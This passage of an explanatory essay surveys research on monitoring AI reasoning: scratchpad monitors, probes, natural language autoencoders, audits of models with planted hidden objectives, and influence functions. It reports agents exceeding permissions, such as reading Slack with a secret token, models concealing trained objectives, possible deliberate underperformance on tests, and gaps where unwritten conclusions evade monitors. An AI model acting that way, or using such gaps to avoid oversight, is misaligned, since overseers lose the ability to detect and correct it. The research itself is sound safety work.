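They expect monitoring to work at the last of these levels if the model needs enough passes in a row and nothing else, such as training pressure, has made the scratchpad less informative. The argument from long plans therefore still holds for a model that has to deliberate at length about the harmful aim, but it is weaker for a model that does a long, legitimate task in writing while an unwritten conclusion influences a few of its decisions.

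These results come from four open models in the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, including one with only 8 billion weights. A patient's sex may also be good evidence for a diagnosis, and the method can't identify which individual answers this information changed. But the models had no apparent reason to hide its influence, so a scratchpad can evidently leave out something important without intent to conceal it.

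### Whether unreliability is a protection

Out-of-context reasoning often fails. GPT-3 acted on the chatbot descriptions only 17% of the time, and later models could not combine two invented facts at all. One might conclude that out-of-context reasoning is too unreliable for any model to base a dangerous plan on.

Unreliable out-of-context reasoning makes long unwritten plans less likely to succeed. If a plan needs ten unwritten inferences and each independently succeeds 80% of the time, all ten succeed in only about 11% of attempts. But some harmful acts need fewer inferences, and a single bad conclusion that affects 1% of runs will affect 10,000 runs in a million. Unreliability also makes it harder for a developer to predict which conclusions a model has drawn. A hundred tests could easily miss a conclusion that the model acts on once in a thousand runs.

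The failures are also becoming less common. In the time-horizon tests, Astra made ten lookups in a row with perfect accuracy and no scratchpad. On questions about cause and effect it scored 100%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It did much worse on some puzzles, solving 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar but involve arithmetic. So we can't tell from these results whether it could work out a particular kind of plan without a scratchpad.

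Most of the failures involved facts that appeared only in a short round of finetuning. Facts about AI models and how people test them are more like the familiar facts that models combine well, so the unreliability of out-of-context reasoning is poor protection in the case that worries researchers most.

### What actions reveal

Even if the scratchpad is blank, an agent has to act to cause harm, and a monitor can see its actions. Sometimes that is enough. When Astra used a secret token to read Slack messages, the monitor could see this from its commands and compare them with what the user had allowed.

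Other actions are ambiguous, and a better monitor doesn't necessarily help. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets of tasks, but when both had to detect misbehaviour from actions alone, Astra caught 54% of cases and GPT-5.5 caught 56%. With the scratchpad, both caught 99%. The monitors had to answer immediately in this test and might have done better with time to reason, but the improvement with the scratchpad suggests that the actions often didn't contain the evidence.

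Actions can also become less informative as models change. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested Ouro, the open looped model, with different numbers of loops. Monitors given only its final answers did much worse than those given its scratchpads, and on some tasks the gap widened with more loops. In several examples, the answers got shorter and no longer explained how a hint in the prompt had affected them, though the scratchpads still did. The examples are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't treat them as evidence of intentional concealment.

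A scratchpad is also useful after something has gone wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this point about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents took actions far outside their task. It calls the incident arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. Investigators can use logs to find out what an agent did, but if the agent acted on a conclusion it formed in training, neither the logs nor the scratchpad may show why, and the developer won't know what to correct.

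### Asking about a tendency

Scratchpad monitoring can miss misbehaviour that doesn't start with a plan. For example, a model that has learned to take risks can choose the riskier option without first writing that it likes risk. Pachocki concedes this limit. Leaving the scratchpad unsupervised gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad aims there, but the model may still not write down tendencies "that don't rely on using the chain-of-thought".

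A developer may be able to find such a tendency by asking the model about it. Models finetuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, though their training data never described this tendency. Such a question can reveal a tendency that would never appear in the scratchpad during an ordinary task, and the developer can ask it before anyone uses the model.

However, a developer who doesn't know what a model picked up in pretraining has to choose among many possible questions. Choosing is easier after training a model to take risks, because the developer knows to ask about risk. The answers are also less reliable for deployed models, which tend to describe themselves in generic terms. A model may also be able to report only part of its own habit. Wang and colleagues trained models to take risks only after a trigger, and those models could not report that they had a trigger.

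## Other ways to find out what a model has learned

A developer who wants to know why a model answered an English question in German can read the scratchpad or ask the model to describe itself. The developer can also record the network's internal states, search the training data, or change that data and train again. Some of these methods require the developer to already have a hypothesis to test, while others produce hypotheses that still need to be confirmed.

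### Probes

Probes, which Slocum and colleagues used to test for belief in implanted facts, can also help to monitor a model as it runs. A linear probe takes the vector for a token and computes the probability that some statement about the run is true,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the vector, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from labelled examples. Someone has to supply those examples, so a probe can only answer a question that a researcher thought of asking.

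Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, used probes to test how much a monitor loses when a model stops writing out its reasoning. They compared versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on school mathematics and common-sense questions. One version answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and two reasoned in a short series of internal states, much as Coconut does. Some prompts contained a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and the monitor had to determine from that run alone whether the hint had changed the answer. The researchers checked its verdicts by also running the model without the hint.

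The hint was always correct, so the monitor had to distinguish a model that copied the answer from one that would have found it anyway. If the hint had been wrong, the monitor could usually have told from the wrong answer that the model had followed it.

A probe on the internal states for the answer was the best monitor for most tasks and versions of the model. The researchers scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random run that relied on the hint than to a random run that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. On mathematics problems outside its training data, the probe scored 0.90 for the version that answered immediately and 0.91 for the one that wrote out its steps.

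Monitors that read the written steps did about as well in mathematics, because the steps contradicted the answer in 79% of the runs where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, where one can find plausible support for almost any option, the chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the runs where the hint had changed the answer and 7% of the others. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-following runs with reasoning about a different question, a text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

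Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the network's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. This is encouraging, but their setup made detection fairly easy, because they finetuned the models to rely on hints and trained the probe on labelled examples of the same behaviour. On a new set of common-sense questions, the probe scored 0.74 for one latent-reasoning model and 0.53, hardly better than guessing, for the other. They also tested only one small base model and one kind of hint.

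### Internal states as text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an internal state without anyone having to ask a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a single vector *h* and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the vector. Training reduces the error

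‖*h* − reconstruction(text)‖².

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the average vector. It is 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Initial training on another model's summaries gets the two copies to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training brings them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

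This training does not reward true or even readable text. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, but the researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

One of their cases resembles the German answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The NLA's text mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. (When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.) This led them to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

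An NLA can also reveal reasoning within forward passes. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's text, the model had already worked out 491 before the tool returned a result, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this.

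The researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the text for any of them referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected an evaluation. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations but do not show how strongly the model suspected anything.

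NLAs often invent details. One NLA, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read an NLA's output for its general themes and trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) instead reports that unsupported details increase with training, and proposes a different training signal to limit them.

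A text can identify a vector without describing it well, much as a number plate identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which the text was enough to pick the right vector out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same vectors.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how useful natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions are for finding things a model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given NLA descriptions of its own internal states than when given the original passage. The model evidently had information it could not use when asked directly.

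The results for reasoning were weaker. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen solve mathematics problems without a scratchpad and checked whether the NLA's text mentioned a plausible method. It did so more often early in training but then less often, although the reconstructions kept getting better. Scores on a test of whether the text showed that a misleading hint had caused an answer stopped improving after the first fifth of training. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* also studied mathematics in a single forward pass and concluded, for the NLAs available for open models, "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

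Bazzani and Mossing suggest that internal states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Ferreira and colleagues did find such information using a probe, but they had finetuned the models to follow hints and trained the probe on labelled examples. A developer who already suspects a specific influence may therefore do better with a probe, while an NLA is more useful for identifying possible influences in the first place.

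The computation NLAs require also limits how widely developers can use them. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each vector, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A linear probe needs only one small calculation per vector and could run all the time.

### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers can test whether such tools would help in an investigation by planting something in a model and having an auditor look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, partly by training it on documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model. This version's pretraining data included synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during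 reinforcement learning, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. It had to discover that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models, so noticing a habit such as the chocolate was not enough. The auditor could always talk to the audited model, and its additional tools varied. One was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into recurring patterns that someone then has to interpret.

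| Access to training data | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor could find the objective with an NLA, but a sparse autoencoder did not help |
| Pretraining documents only | Searching them worked well, and an NLA added nothing |
| All training data | An NLA raised the success rate, but a sparse autoencoder did not |

Auditors with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining documents. They apparently assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there, but the invented paper was in the pretraining documents.

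Success without the training data matters because outside auditors often won't have it. Auditors in earlier work relied on that data, either directly or through a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents. The NLA's own training did not include these documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from them. The results also depended on the choice of layer, since an NLA for a later layer produced text about individual habits but not about reward models.

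In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) audited 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations, and trained all of them not to admit it. An auditing agent could make ten guesses about each model. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of audits.

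The best additional tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This tool, which did not examine the network's internal states, raised the success rate to 58.0% overall, and to more than 80% for models that had learned from documents. For models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that read or changed internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the behaviour came from documents, but made almost no difference if it came from conversations. The tests did not include NLAs, which came out a few months later. Tools that produced good clues in separate tests did not always help in an audit, because the agent sometimes used them too little or could not tell the clues from noise.

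The experiments on narrow finetuning suggest that training on documents about one invented topic may also leave clearer traces than ordinary pretraining does. Finding a planted objective is therefore only moderate evidence that an auditor would find one that nobody planted.

### Tracing an answer to documents

Once a developer knows that a model has learned something odd, the next task is to find the documents responsible. An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each document in turn would give a more direct answer, but would be far too expensive. The estimate is

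influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document).

Here *g* is the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction of a text. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, learning to predict the document also makes the answer more likely. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the model's error on the training data as a whole rises when the weights move in each direction.

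A network with two weights shows why *H* matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (2, 1), document A's is (3, 1) and document B's is (−1, 2). Without *H*, A has an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and B has 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Now suppose changing the first weight raises the training loss ten times as much as an equal change to the second. Then A has an influence of 6/10 + 1 = 1.6 and B has −2/10 + 2 = 1.8, so B is slightly more influential. In a real model, *H* would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it.

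*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first study to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. It warned that results from the pretrained models it used might not apply to the larger assistant whose answers it aimed to explain.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions by removing text and retraining. For a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. They then used the facts that a small model knew only if its training data included those sentences. Influence functions should have ranked the removed sentences near the top, but even with the best approximation, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names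 when the training data was Wikipedia, and at most 35% when it was another collection. Grammatical patterns were sometimes much easier, and the corresponding figure reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars".

Many of the other highly ranked sentences mentioned only one of the names. Ranking them highly may still be right, because a model may learn something useful about Warsaw from a sentence that doesn't mention Poland. Removing the sentences lowered the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts that Wikipedia supported well. The filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can sometimes guess a likely answer, but this model may also have inferred some facts from related ones.

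An influence function estimates the effect of leaving out a document, which is the wrong measure for a conclusion that a model draws from many documents. Leaving out any one of the documents about City 50337, for example, would have made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's answer. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose facts and patterns that seemed to depend on particular sentences. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which used invented facts so that all their sources were known, reports that repetition makes a fact harder to trace even when documents state it outright.

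### Changing the pretraining data

Researchers can test the effect of a whole body of text by training models with and without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with writing about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, varying only how much the data discussed AI systems and how it portrayed their behavior. They presented each model with situations in which an AI assistant could act well or badly, for example by making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before they were trained as assistants. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

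| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Picking at random would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary web text does not show a preference for the bad action. The clearest result is the fall to 9% and 6%. The extra documents described how AI systems behave, and the model chose accordingly when the prompt identified it as an AI assistant. This is much like learning from documents that Pangolin answers in German, except that the learning took place during pretraining.

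The effect also persisted after further training as an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. Oddly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. The tests were short questions with two options, not real tasks, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each mixture of data.

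These experiments give much firmer evidence of cause than influence functions do. But training each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, even though the models were far smaller than leading ones. A company could use this method to study the effect of a large category of documents, but not to investigate every strange answer.

### What a low score without a scratchpad rules out

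A developer can also measure what a model can do when it must answer immediately. A low score shows that the model usually fails those tasks with those prompts. Another prompt may work much better, as the one with a meaningless count did for Claude Opus 4. The model might also do badly on purpose. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore recommends measuring this ability after substantial finetuning on similar tasks, which makes both explanations for a low score less likely.

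A model that fails all *n* independent attempts may still be able to succeed occasionally. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/*n*, so a hundred failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

We can also infer little from a low score about conclusions that the model reached during training, since the model only has to recall those. And if a test question reverses the order in which a fact appeared in the training data, the model may fail to answer because of the reversal curse, even if it knows the fact.

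Still, a low score can make a clean scratchpad more reassuring if the model fails even after finetuning and the test tasks resemble the dangerous one. Failing at long chains of trivia would not be enough, as GPT-6 Astra's success at mathematics shows.

### Disclosing what an architecture allows

Developers could also choose networks that leave less room for unwritten reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum advises its industry to prefer, other things being equal, designs that need a scratchpad for long chains of reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". It says those methods can't do so yet, and the mixed results for NLAs support that. The Forum doesn't propose banning other designs, and it treats the loss of monitorability as a drawback to weigh against other considerations.

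Outsiders can't judge whether a company is following such advice unless they know something about its models. In the same proposal, Redwood Research asks companies for three things:

- Regular reports, confirmed by outside evaluators, of how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Opaque serial depth would be the usual measure.
- Their evidence about how easy their models are to monitor, with outside experts able to see the full results and run their own tests.
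- A published policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, including what would persuade them that a deeper design was safe to monitor.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company uses only internally. Redwood argues that a design is cheaper to abandon at that stage. The evaluators could interview employees without seeing the design itself, and employees would have a way to alert them to false statements. A company could reveal less by giving the depth as a multiple of a published open model's depth.

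Redwood also suggests comparing how much a new design improves a model's abilities with and without a scratchpad. If reasoning without a scratchpad improves much more than expected from the model's overall improvement, the design probably makes latent reasoning easier. This comparison could also reveal a network that makes better use of the same depth. Measuring depth can also miss some private communication between models, such as when one agent passes stored internal vectors to another.

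*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also asks developers to report how natural their models' scratchpads are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the scratchpad improves detection. The paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

### Which methods could explain the German answer

The German answer depends on two facts, that the company's chatbot is Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. If both facts are in the prompt and the model writes out the inference, the scratchpad is enough to explain the answer. The table compares what the other methods could add when the facts come from training.

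| Method | The model recalls both facts in writing | It combines them in a forward pass | It stored the conclusion during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Not where the facts came from | Pangolin or German, if someone trained a probe to detect it | German, but perhaps no trace of Pangolin |
| NLA | At most a clue to where they came from | Possibly Pangolin and German | Possibly German |
| Influence functions | Some of the source documents, unreliably | Some of the source documents, unreliably | The same, but harder if many documents contributed |
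| Retraining without certain documents | Whether the model needed them | Whether the model needed them | Whether the model needed them |
| Test without a scratchpad | Whether the model also manages without writing | That it can answer without writing | That it can answer without writing |
| Opaque serial depth | Nothing | A limit on how many steps it could take | Nothing |

The hardest question is whether the model combined the facts as it answered or recalled a stored conclusion. If Pangolin appeared in an NLA's text before the answer, that would suggest the model had combined the facts. But Ye and colleagues' small network represented many intermediate answers before it could use them, so the name might be present without affecting the answer.

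Changing the internal state would be a better test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot. At the end of the first line, the NLA's text already mentioned "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and edited the related words. The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors, and they added the difference to the model's internal state. After this change, the model often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

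A developer could try replacing Pangolin with a chatbot that answers in French. If the model switched to French, it was probably using the name to work out the language. If the model still answered in German, it might have stored the conclusion, or the edit might have failed, as it did about half the time with the rhyme.
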